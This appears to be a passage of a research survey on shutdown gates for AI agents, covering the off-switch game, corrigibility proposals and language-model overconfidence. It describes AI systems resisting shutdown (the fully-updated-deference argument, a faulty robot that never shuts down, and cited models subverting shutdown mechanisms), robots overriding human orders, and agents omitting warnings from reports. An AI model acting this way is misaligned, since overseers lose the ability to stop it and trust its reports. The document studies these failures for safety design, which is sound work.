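Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make the case more general. In their model, a human repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot learns from them what she wants and chooses its own action after each one. They prove that a robot with the right model of the human never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed an order only if that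 order was the best available. The less rational the human, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying.

This is a serious argument for a confidence gate. The robot considers the order and then decides for itself whether to obey, much as the gate's designer wants the agent to do. If its probabilities are right, nobody can object to its decisions on the basis of results.

But the toddler example depends mostly on how little his pressing the switch reveals about the drive. Suppose he presses it half the time, however well the car is driving, and that a bad drive would do ten times as much harm as a good one would do good. His press is no evidence of a bad drive, so carrying on is worthwhile if the drive is more than 91% likely to be good. Now give the switch to operators like those in the 10,000-run example, who stop 80% of bad runs and 1% of good ones. With the same stakes, carrying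 on after they press it is worthwhile only if the car was more than 99.88% sure beforehand that the drive would be good. The threshold is higher because the operators' order is much better evidence than the toddler's, even though the car drives equally well in both cases.

A toddler isn't an authorised person, so the manufacturer can give the switch to a parent or a remote operator instead of him, and the car never has to estimate its own confidence. Milli and colleagues draw about the right distinction with two examples. A car should give way to its owner if she takes over because it is driving too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A lock on the controls would prevent the child's accident. The owner is closer to the database operator, who has seen something going wrong and is entitled to act on it.

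Incomplete models are a bigger problem for the gate. Milli and colleagues simulated a human who judges actions by ten features. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but eventually still did better than one that always obeyed. A migration agent that considers record counts and copying errors but not lawsuits has an incomplete model, so it would treat the operator's order as a mistake because it sees no reason for it. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

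### A sign error that makes every order look wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a human wants from what the human does. In the paper's example, a robot has to choose between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error by the programmers makes the robot's code value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50.

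Suppose the risky option is the bad one, and the human orders the robot to take the safe one, which is worth 1. The faulty robot thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that instead. Before the damage is done, she orders it to shut down, which is worth 0. The robot still thinks the risky option is worth at least 2, so it carries on and she loses 50.

The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in all the other cases, that would add only 1.9, so no strategy of hers can give her a positive average, with or without the shutdown button. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, she can order the safe option and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. She then gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

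The faulty robot starts with the correct 50–50 odds on which outcome is true and assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time. But it assigns zero probability to its values having the wrong sign, the only thing that would make her order sensible. Theorem 1 doesn't protect her because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey adds that wrong starting probabilities (a wrong prior) could cause the same problem. His 10% is an assumption, so the scenario shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

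Milli and colleagues suggested a test for a faulty model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, checks whether its model can account for them, and keeps obeying if the model can't. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. Its model treats two actions as the same one, and whenever the robot decides on that action, it performs the worse of the two. During the trial it seems to predict every order perfectly. Afterwards it chooses the worse action every time, so if the better action is shutting down, it never shuts down again.

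Hard-coding has a weakness too. If the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work, it takes that route. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and overrides everything else, and for a system with no incentive to remove it. In the database example, the module could be a separate program that cuts off the agent's database access without consulting any score.

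### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies to a robot whose code has no bugs. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI infers that blue is probably wrong. It could gamble on red paperclips or staples, or make some of each. By the reasoning of the off-switch game, it might do better to let the programmer switch it off, because people know what they want and will pursue it themselves. But it could also stay on, find out which of the two they want, and make that.

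Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned this gap. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they write, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The argument from fully updated deference turns this gap into an objection to the whole approach:

1. The system defers only because people know something about its goal that it doesn't.
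2. It can learn this in other ways while it stays on, for instance by watching people or asking them.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it will pursue its goal at least as well as people would with the system switched off.
4. It can foresee all this, so it already expects staying on to be better than being switched off.
5. The goal it will end up with differs from what people really want, because nobody knows how to write a learning rule that is sure to find the right one.

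The first four premises imply that the system will resist being switched off. The fifth makes the resistance harmful.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach have replied that the fifth premise is about a misspecified prior. Suppose the system starts by giving people's true preferences some probability, and updates correctly. If it then concludes that staying on is better for them, it is right on average, and they lose nothing. The harm comes when its prior gives their true preferences no probability, because no evidence can then lead the system to them. On this view, the problem is the prior rather than learning while switched on, and a bad prior would damage most other approaches too.

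The reply is right about the source of the harm, but it doesn't help the person with the button. As Carey argues, a shutdown button is for the case where every other safeguard has failed, and a bad prior is one of those failures. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach, discussed this in an exchange reproduced on Astral Codex Ten. Russell argued that a rule for learning preferences is real progress, just as writing a square-root algorithm is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also maintained that the system would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that learning the goal is easier than writing it out by hand, but said this doesn't make the system any easier to shut down. He argued that even a perfect learning rule would produce a system that pursued the right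 goal and still didn't let anyone stop it.

The argument is weaker when applied to an ordinary agent than to a superintelligence. An agent halfway through a migration can't learn about a lawsuit by watching the database, and the person it would have to ask has just told it to stop. The argument also treats shutdown as permanent. A confidence gate makes the agent resolve the question before stopping, but if the operator can restart it, it can stop first and let someone resolve the question afterwards, which delays the work briefly.

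### Later versions of the game

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a set of her preferences between pairs of options, for example about how much butter she likes in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these and then decides whether to act, do nothing or leave the decision to her. If she sometimes chooses wrongly, a robot that has no uncertainty about her tastes never defers to her, even if its estimate is wrong.

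In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only its best estimate never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty did defer and performed similarly, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none. In another version, where communicating carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty overrides even a rational human, because it would incur the penalty without learning anything from her answer.

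The original game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues drop this assumption, so the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. A perfectly rational human may then stop a good action because she hasn't seen what the AI has. Their main result, as Nayebi summarises it in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), is that giving the human more information can make the AI less inclined to wait for her. This happens because the AI's choice to wait also gives her information.

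Giving an operator more information can lead an agent to wait for her approval less often. Suppose an agent can act, wait for the operator or switch itself off, but can't explain its choice. In 90% of runs it has checked every record, and in the rest it hasn't. At first the operator's screen shows only legal holds, which affect one run in a thousand. The best plan is for the agent to wait in the checked runs and switch itself off in the others. Then someone adds an alarm that sounds in half of all runs but signals disaster only in an unchecked run. Waiting is now the better choice in unchecked runs, because the operator can use the alarm to tell which of them are safe. But she can't tell checked runs from unchecked ones, so if the agent waited in both, she would needlessly stop half of the checked runs. If a good run is worth +10 and a bad one −100, the best plan is now for the agent to act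 without asking in the checked runs and wait only in the unchecked ones. It therefore waits in 10% of runs instead of 90%.

### Ranking obedience above the task

All these results come from systems that weigh obedience against the value of the task. Nayebi proposes removing that trade-off. His agent has five goals, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each goal has a weight, and the task can add or subtract at most a fixed amount of value. The weights must be far enough apart that the four lower goals combined can't outweigh waiting for approval.

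For example, let B be 100 and give the task a weight of 1, irreversible effects 300, truth 400, the off switch 500 and waiting 700. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so with a weight of 700, acting lowers its score by 1,400 compared with waiting. The most it could gain by acting is 800 for truth, 300 for irreversible effects and 200 for the task, or 1,300 in total. It therefore waits even if it is completely certain that the task is worth 100. In the earlier example, a change in the chance of harm from 1.5% to 1% was enough to produce an override, but no change in confidence can produce one here.

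In a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar design by a different method. They give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of task value can be a reason to evade it. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. So a developer can't establish this priority just by writing it into the instructions.

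Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit on average also has conditions. The human must be vigilant, meaning that she switches the agent off whenever continuing looks worse given the information she has. Switching off must also be harmless on average at the start, which is reasonable to assume for a database with saved progress but not for a crane with a beam half in place. In addition, an agent that waits for approval before every action takes up a lot of someone's time.

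The weights also fail to protect people if the agent measures its goals badly. Nayebi accounts for this with an upper limit on the chance of failure, which rises with the error in the learned scores. In the example above, if the agent's total score for a situation can be wrong by up to 10 points, on a scale that runs to well over a thousand in each direction, the upper limit for a single step is at least 93%, which offers little assurance. Wider gaps between the weights would help, but the limit depends on the largest error in any situation, including situations that nobody tested. For current language models, Nayebi suggests taking the score for waiting from the log-probability of a stop token, so even this design would rely on a number that the model produces.

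## Miscalibration in language models and the effect of preference fine-tuning

In the off-switch example, the robot overrode the human because it put the chance of harm at 1% when the true chance was 10%. Language models often misjudge their chances of being right by much more than that, and they are usually overconfident. Much of the overconfidence appears late in training, when developers turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

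Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Next, preference fine-tuning pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. One method is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Another is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

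Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented how RLHF affected the model's calibration, but the reports they reviewed on later models did not include such an analysis.

### Why base models are often well calibrated

During pretraining, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training penalises it by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the model has read many passages like the present one, and the answer that followed was B in 70% of them and C in the rest. If it gives B a probability of q and C the remainder, its average penalty is

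−0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.93 at q = 0.95. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, so the model does best by matching the frequency. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) likewise argues that, for whole answers, minimising this penalty brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies in its training data.

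Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of confidence because the answer is a single letter, so the probability of the next token is the probability of the answer and isn't split among different wordings. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models' ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10.

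That result doesn't hold for every kind of confidence. When the researchers asked the same base models to state their confidence as a percentage, ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52. Even a perfectly trained base model only matches the frequencies in its training text, so if most websites repeat a mistake, the model will give that mistake a high probability.

### How later training raises confidence

Reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a reward, which changes the best value of q. Suppose the model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and B is still correct 70% of the time. Choosing B with probability q earns on average

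0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q,

which is highest at q = 1. Training therefore pushes B's probability towards 100%, although B is correct no more often than before. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier probabilities, but it may not help much. With the common form of that penalty and a weight of 0.1, the best value of q is still 99.2%. Xie and colleagues give this as the reason why reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. An answer with even a slight advantage keeps gaining probability at each update.

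DPO does something similar. Its loss always falls when the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one widens. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, show that the pressure to widen the gap fades as the gap grows but never reaches zero, even if the model has no information about either answer. They also ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same data. After the first pass, the model gave 1,630 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. After the eighth, it gave 2,409, and its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%.

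When several answers are acceptable, preference fine-tuning can lead a model to assign nearly all the probability to the one people slightly prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Xiao and others, who call this preference collapse and attribute some of the miscalibration to it.

Another proposed cause affects the model's wording. People can't rate every answer during RLHF, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. According to Leng and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. Suppose an agent can end its report with "all records match" or with "the records I checked match, but I skipped the archived accounts". If the reward model scores the first higher even when the agent skipped those accounts, the agent learns during training to leave out the warning.

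Grading may contribute too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and others that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly then averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost the model 9 points, guessing would raise its average score only when it was more than 90% likely to be right. This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it would attach 97% to the guess, since it could guess and still report 10%. A reward for confident wording could account for the overconfidence.

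The experiments support these explanations only partly. Xie and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, on seven tasks. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with more reinforcement learning and to 0.117 with DPO, although the theory implies that calibration should have got worse. The researchers attribute the improvement to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and success even if confidence doesn't change. That fits with the AUROC, which barely changed under reinforcement learning (0.806 to 0.809) and fell to 0.785 under DPO.

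*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, worsens its calibration. Sahoo rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts, with a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. If the training had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 38% of the time, so the increase is not statistically significant and the "collapse" in the title is a prediction. The experiment also doesn't show that sycophancy training leaves calibration intact, because the training was short and the model resisted it from the start, correcting the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo calls the starting model pretrained but says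 instruction tuning made it resistant, so earlier training may already have harmed its calibration.

### Base and tuned models on 22,267 questions

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their tuned versions, which had between 7 and 15 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions, such as who directed a film, and always gave its most probable answer. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The researchers counted the wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from these counts.

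| Model | ECE, base → tuned | Wrong answers at 95% or above, base → tuned | Share of answers at 95% or above that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

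Someone who sets a confidence threshold of 95% presumably expects at most 5% of the cases above it to be failures. All five base models met that expectation on these questions, but none of the tuned models did. For two of the tuned models, about a quarter of the answers above the threshold were wrong.

The same counts show how much weaker a high score becomes as evidence. In base Qwen3-8B, a confidence of 95% or more was 44 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. After tuning, it was less than 5 times as common. Suppose those figures applied to the 10,000-run example, where 98% of runs are good and a stop order is 80 times as common in bad runs as in good ones. After a stop order, a run with a high score would be about 96% likely to be good with the base model's signal and about 74% likely with the tuned model's. Only the first would get past a 95% gate, and then only rarely,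 because the base model was that confident in just 18% of its right answers. (Nobody has shown that runs behave like trivia questions, so this illustrates the size of the loss and no more.)

Huang and colleagues also tracked a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had published every stage of its training. The base model gave 63 wrong answers with confidence of 95% or above. That number rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO, and 852 after a final round of reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers. DPO, the preference fine-tuning stage, accounted for much of the increase, but not all of it. The first increase came from imitating example answers, which uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, and the last came from rewards for being correct, with no human preferences involved.

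The study's tables disagree with one another, which is a serious weakness. Tuned Mistral-7B has 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another, while tuned Qwen3-8B has either 1,768 or 924. Tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in one table but raises it in another. Every version of the five-pair comparison shows at least a tenfold increase in confident errors, so the direction of the effect is believable. The ECE figures deserve more caution because they depend on accuracy. The grading looks sound, since two people checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and agreed that 493 were real mistakes.

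It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the chat format, the layout that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to the changed weights. But when they removed the chat format, between about half and 85% of the added errors disappeared, depending on the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format had a much smaller effect on MMLU, where tuning alone raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average and the format added 2.7. Agents normally run in a chat format, so a designer has to deal with both effects anyway.

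### Judging one's own answer

When a gate relies on an agent's report of its progress, the agent is judging its own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models' confidence in an answer depends on whether it is presented as their own. They showed six tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked each model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and as the user's in the other.

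The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model picked from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". Expected calibration error was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The difference in confidence varied a lot between models. When asked for a percentage, Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident in the answer when it appeared as its own, while Llama 3.1 70B was 1.5 points more confident.

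The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, rather than letting the model choose, so three in four answers were wrong and many were ones the model would never have picked. Because only the label changed, the test isolates the label's effect, but it doesn't show how large that effect is for answers a model reaches by itself.

In the migration, the agent's context is a long record of its own commands and remarks. If the software prompts the agent for its confidence that the migration is correct, the agent judges that record as its own work, the condition that produced higher scores in these tests. The operator who sees the unexpected deletion is not judging their own work. A designer could copy the researchers' remedy and present the log as if a user had supplied it, which takes little effort and no retraining. However, if judging its own work raises the agent's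 scores by about the same amount for good and bad runs, this remedy lowers all the scores equally, and the bad runs remain just as hard to identify.

### Repairs and how far they go

The cheapest repair is temperature scaling. For a single confidence score, it works on the odds:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T),

where the odds are c ÷ (1 − c). A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 100%. An engineer picks the T that best fits a set of cases with known results. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried this on four tuned models. With a temperature fitted on the same kind of question as the test, the ECE of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.178 to 0.022. (With a temperature fitted on other material, it rose to 0.251.)

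Another repair mixes the tuned model with the base model it came from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, first measured the damage on a harder version of MMLU. Tuning raised the ECE of Gemma-3-27B, for example, from 0.04 to 0.48. They then merged the two sets of weights. In the simplest form, each weight becomes

(1 − λ) × base weight + λ × tuned weight,

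so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the tuned one. On a set of hard science questions, a merge of Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 0.7 cut ECE from 0.320 to 0.065. It also answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, against 29.1% for the tuned model and 31.5% for the base model, so on that test the better calibration cost nothing.

Merging does make the models worse in other ways. As the base model's share grew, they followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. Hu and colleagues warn that merging could weaken the safety training, and that merged models need their own safety tests. The decline in instruction-following makes merging an awkward trade-off for an agent that people may have to stop, because a stop command is an instruction. Merging also requires both models' weights, so customers who can only access a model through a company's interface can't do it.

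Developers can also build calibration into the training. Huang and colleagues capped the gap that DPO widens, with a lower cap when the original model was unsure. After eight passes, Mistral-7B made 35% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO. After one pass it made only 2.4% fewer, because the gaps had hardly reached the cap. The cap slowed the loss of calibration but didn't prevent it, as ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes, compared with 0.410 without the cap.

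Jin and colleagues instead retrained tuned models to spread their probabilities more widely while still learning the right answers. After training on general questions, their Llama model's ECE on the multiple-choice test fell from 0.178 to 0.105, and its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. When they trained it on the same kind of question as the test, ECE hardly changed, at 0.175, so plain temperature scaling was far better there. Retraining may be worth the effort mainly when nobody knows in advance what kinds of questions the model will get.

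Xie and colleagues got the best results by adding a round of supervised fine-tuning after the reinforcement learning. For tasks such as maths problems, Qwen3-4B wrote its own solutions, and the researchers kept the correct ones as training examples. Training on the original solutions to school maths problems instead cut its accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%. The researchers also trained the model to judge whether its answers were right. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better. But they trained and tested the model on the same seven tasks, which favours the method.

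In one test, that repair made the choice of threshold matter much more. The software looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below the threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. A gate set at 0.5 would therefore have behaved almost the same as one set at 0.9. After the repair, the same change from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

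### What rescaling cannot do

Temperature scaling changes the confidence scores but not which runs share a score. Suppose an agent has finished forty migrations and reported one of two scores for each.

| Runs | Succeeded | Failed | Original score | Score after scaling with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The original scores average 94%, but only 82.5% of the runs succeeded. With T = 2, odds of 81 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The new scores match the success rates in both groups, so ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.63.

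The two failed runs in the top group still have the same score as the eighteen successful ones, so any threshold that delays a mistaken stop in a successful run also delays a justified stop in a failed one.

Scaling also can't repair scores that are in the wrong order. If the runs at 0.988 had failed more often than those at 0.90, every temperature would still have ranked them higher. (With three or more possible answers, a temperature can reorder some cases. A top answer at 90% with a single rival and one at 95% with three equal rivals become 75% and 72% at T = 2. A gate that asks only whether the run is going well has one score, so this doesn't arise.)

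Rescaling is still useful. In this example, it would have corrected the score from 0.988 to 0.90, and a gate at 0.95 would then have delayed no stops. But the software needs information that isn't in the score to separate the two failures from the eighteen successes.

Asking the model again was a poor way to check confident answers from the tuned models in Huang and colleagues' study. They took the questions that Mistral-7B had confidently answered wrong and asked each one ten more times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. About 68% of the errors came back unchanged. Among answers with confidence of 95% or above, agreement between repeated answers was nearly useless for telling right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B.

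Probes did better than output probabilities. A probe on one of Mistral-7B's last layers, trained on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones, reached an AUROC of 0.80 after the model had gone through ten passes of DPO, almost the same as the 0.81 for the base model. Preference fine-tuning had made the output probabilities less reliable without removing the information from the model's internal layers. This is encouraging for internal confidence, but an AUROC of 0.80 means the probe still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about one comparison in five.

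### What is known about larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers need the base version to compare a model before and after tuning, and the companies behind the most capable systems rarely release it. The nearest evidence on a late-2026 frontier model comes from Li and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Astra made many confident mistakes in their tests. Those tests can't show whether preference fine-tuning caused the mistakes, because nobody outside OpenAI can run them on the base model.

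Among the open models, larger size improves calibration somewhat. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the larger tuned model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, for example, the larger model had an ECE of 0.11 and the smaller one 0.17. On Huang and colleagues' factual questions, however, tuned Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than tuned Qwen3-8B.

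A larger model may also be better calibrated only because it is more accurate. If a model reports 99% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0.04. If it reports the same confidence on harder tasks, where it is right 70% of the time, its ECE rises to 0.29.

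## How well agents judge tasks they have not finished

A stop order usually reaches an agent partway through a task. The agent's confidence is then a forecast of how likely the whole run is to succeed, given what the agent has seen so far and assuming nobody stops it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) call this P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. In the migration example, the agent's 97% confidence has to account for the tables it hasn't opened yet as well as the ones it has copied.

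Predicting whether an unfinished task will succeed is harder than judging one answer, partly because errors compound. Suppose a migration has thirty steps and any single mistake ruins it. If each step is 99% reliable, the run succeeds 74% of the time, and if each step is 98% reliable, 55% of the time. In this example, an agent that misjudges its reliability per step by one percentage point misjudges the run's chance of success by 19 points. Real agents often notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their chance of success, but their forecasts then also have to include the chance of recovery.

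Tools can fail in ways unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as when an interface breaks or a search returns bad data. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) point out in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that an early mistake, like choosing the wrong tool, can spoil every later step and still leave the agent highly confident in the result. The last step may look fine because the mistake happened ten steps earlier.

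A plausible partial result can also make an agent overconfident. One task in Kaddour and colleagues' study was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before any code was written, an agent put the chance of success at 45% because it saw a risk of getting the exact name of a setting wrong. After seeing a tidy patch that in fact failed, an agent running on the same model put the chance at 82%.

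### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three frontier models of the time, attempted them. A run could last about fifteen minutes, and it succeeded if the patch passed the tests.

The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. It could read files and search the code's history but couldn't run or change anything. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the code. During the work, it saw the record of the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and was asked once to judge whether the patch was correct and once to look for bugs before judging.

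The table gives the average estimate and the AUROC. (Some of the averages are worked out from the reported gap between estimate and success rate.)

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% succeeded | Gemini 3 Pro, 22% succeeded | Claude Opus 4.5, 27% succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, AUROC 0.62 | 99%, AUROC 0.53 | 64%, AUROC 0.64 |
| 25% of steps | 67%, AUROC 0.53 | 87%, AUROC 0.49 | 58%, AUROC 0.62 |
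| 50% of steps | 63%, AUROC 0.51 | 80%, AUROC 0.64 | 37%, AUROC 0.52 |
| 75% of steps | 47%, AUROC 0.53 | 67%, AUROC 0.64 | 17%, AUROC 0.52 |
| After | 73%, AUROC 0.58 | 77%, AUROC 0.51 | 61%, AUROC 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61%, AUROC 0.55 | 62%, AUROC 0.57 | 47%, AUROC 0.64 |

Nearly every average estimate is too high, most by 25 points or more. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%.

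The estimates fell as the work went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Confidence fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other, so the drop was little help in telling which runs were going wrong. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded (by 46 points) than in those that failed (by 38). When the estimating agent saw the finished patch instead of the record of the work, Claude's average went back up from 17% to 61%.

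By the three-quarter mark, Claude had become about as pessimistic as the results warranted, with its average confidence only ten points from the true success rate. But its AUROC was 0.52, which means it was barely better than chance at telling which runs would succeed.

Asking the agents to look for bugs cut the share of failing runs with an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%, but roughly doubled the price per task, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the request lowered estimates equally in successful and failing runs, and it left ECE at 0.30, while simply rescaling the original estimates brought ECE down to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failing runs, as they should, but there were so few runs that the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues tried the request only on finished patches, so its effect halfway through a run is unknown.

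The sample is small, at 100 tasks, and Gemini succeeded on only 22 of them. The overconfidence is far too large to be noise, but the apparent advantage of asking before the work rather than after it could easily be noise, since the 95% interval for Claude's AUROC before the work runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

Because Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent, their numbers are harder to apply to a gate that asks the working agent itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own, so a designer might hope to fix the problem by having a fresh agent read the log, but Kaddour and colleagues' fresh agents were still badly overconfident. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

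By contrast, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. So a designer can't assume that an agent will grow either more or less cautious as it works. Every model they tested was overconfident, and newer and larger models were generally no better at telling success from failure, although successive Claude models did improve. They also found that the models' decisions about whether to take on a task were roughly rational given their estimates of success, and that the poor decisions came from inflated estimates.

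### A gate at the halfway point

The averages in the table put limits on what a gate with a threshold t of 0.70 would do. A quarter of the way through Gemini's runs, the average estimate was 87%, so at least 57% of the estimates must have been 0.70 or more. The AUROC at that point was 0.49, which means failing runs were about as likely to be above the threshold as successful ones. The gate would therefore probably have delayed the stop in more than half of the failing runs. Since 78% of Gemini's runs failed, roughly three quarters of the delays would have come in failing runs, even if the operator had chosen which runs to stop at random.

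Three quarters of the way through Claude's runs, its estimates averaged 17%, so at most 24% of them can have reached 70%. The same gate would therefore have let most stops through. It would have done so nearly as often in good runs, so the operator would have benefited from luck rather than from the system's good judgment.

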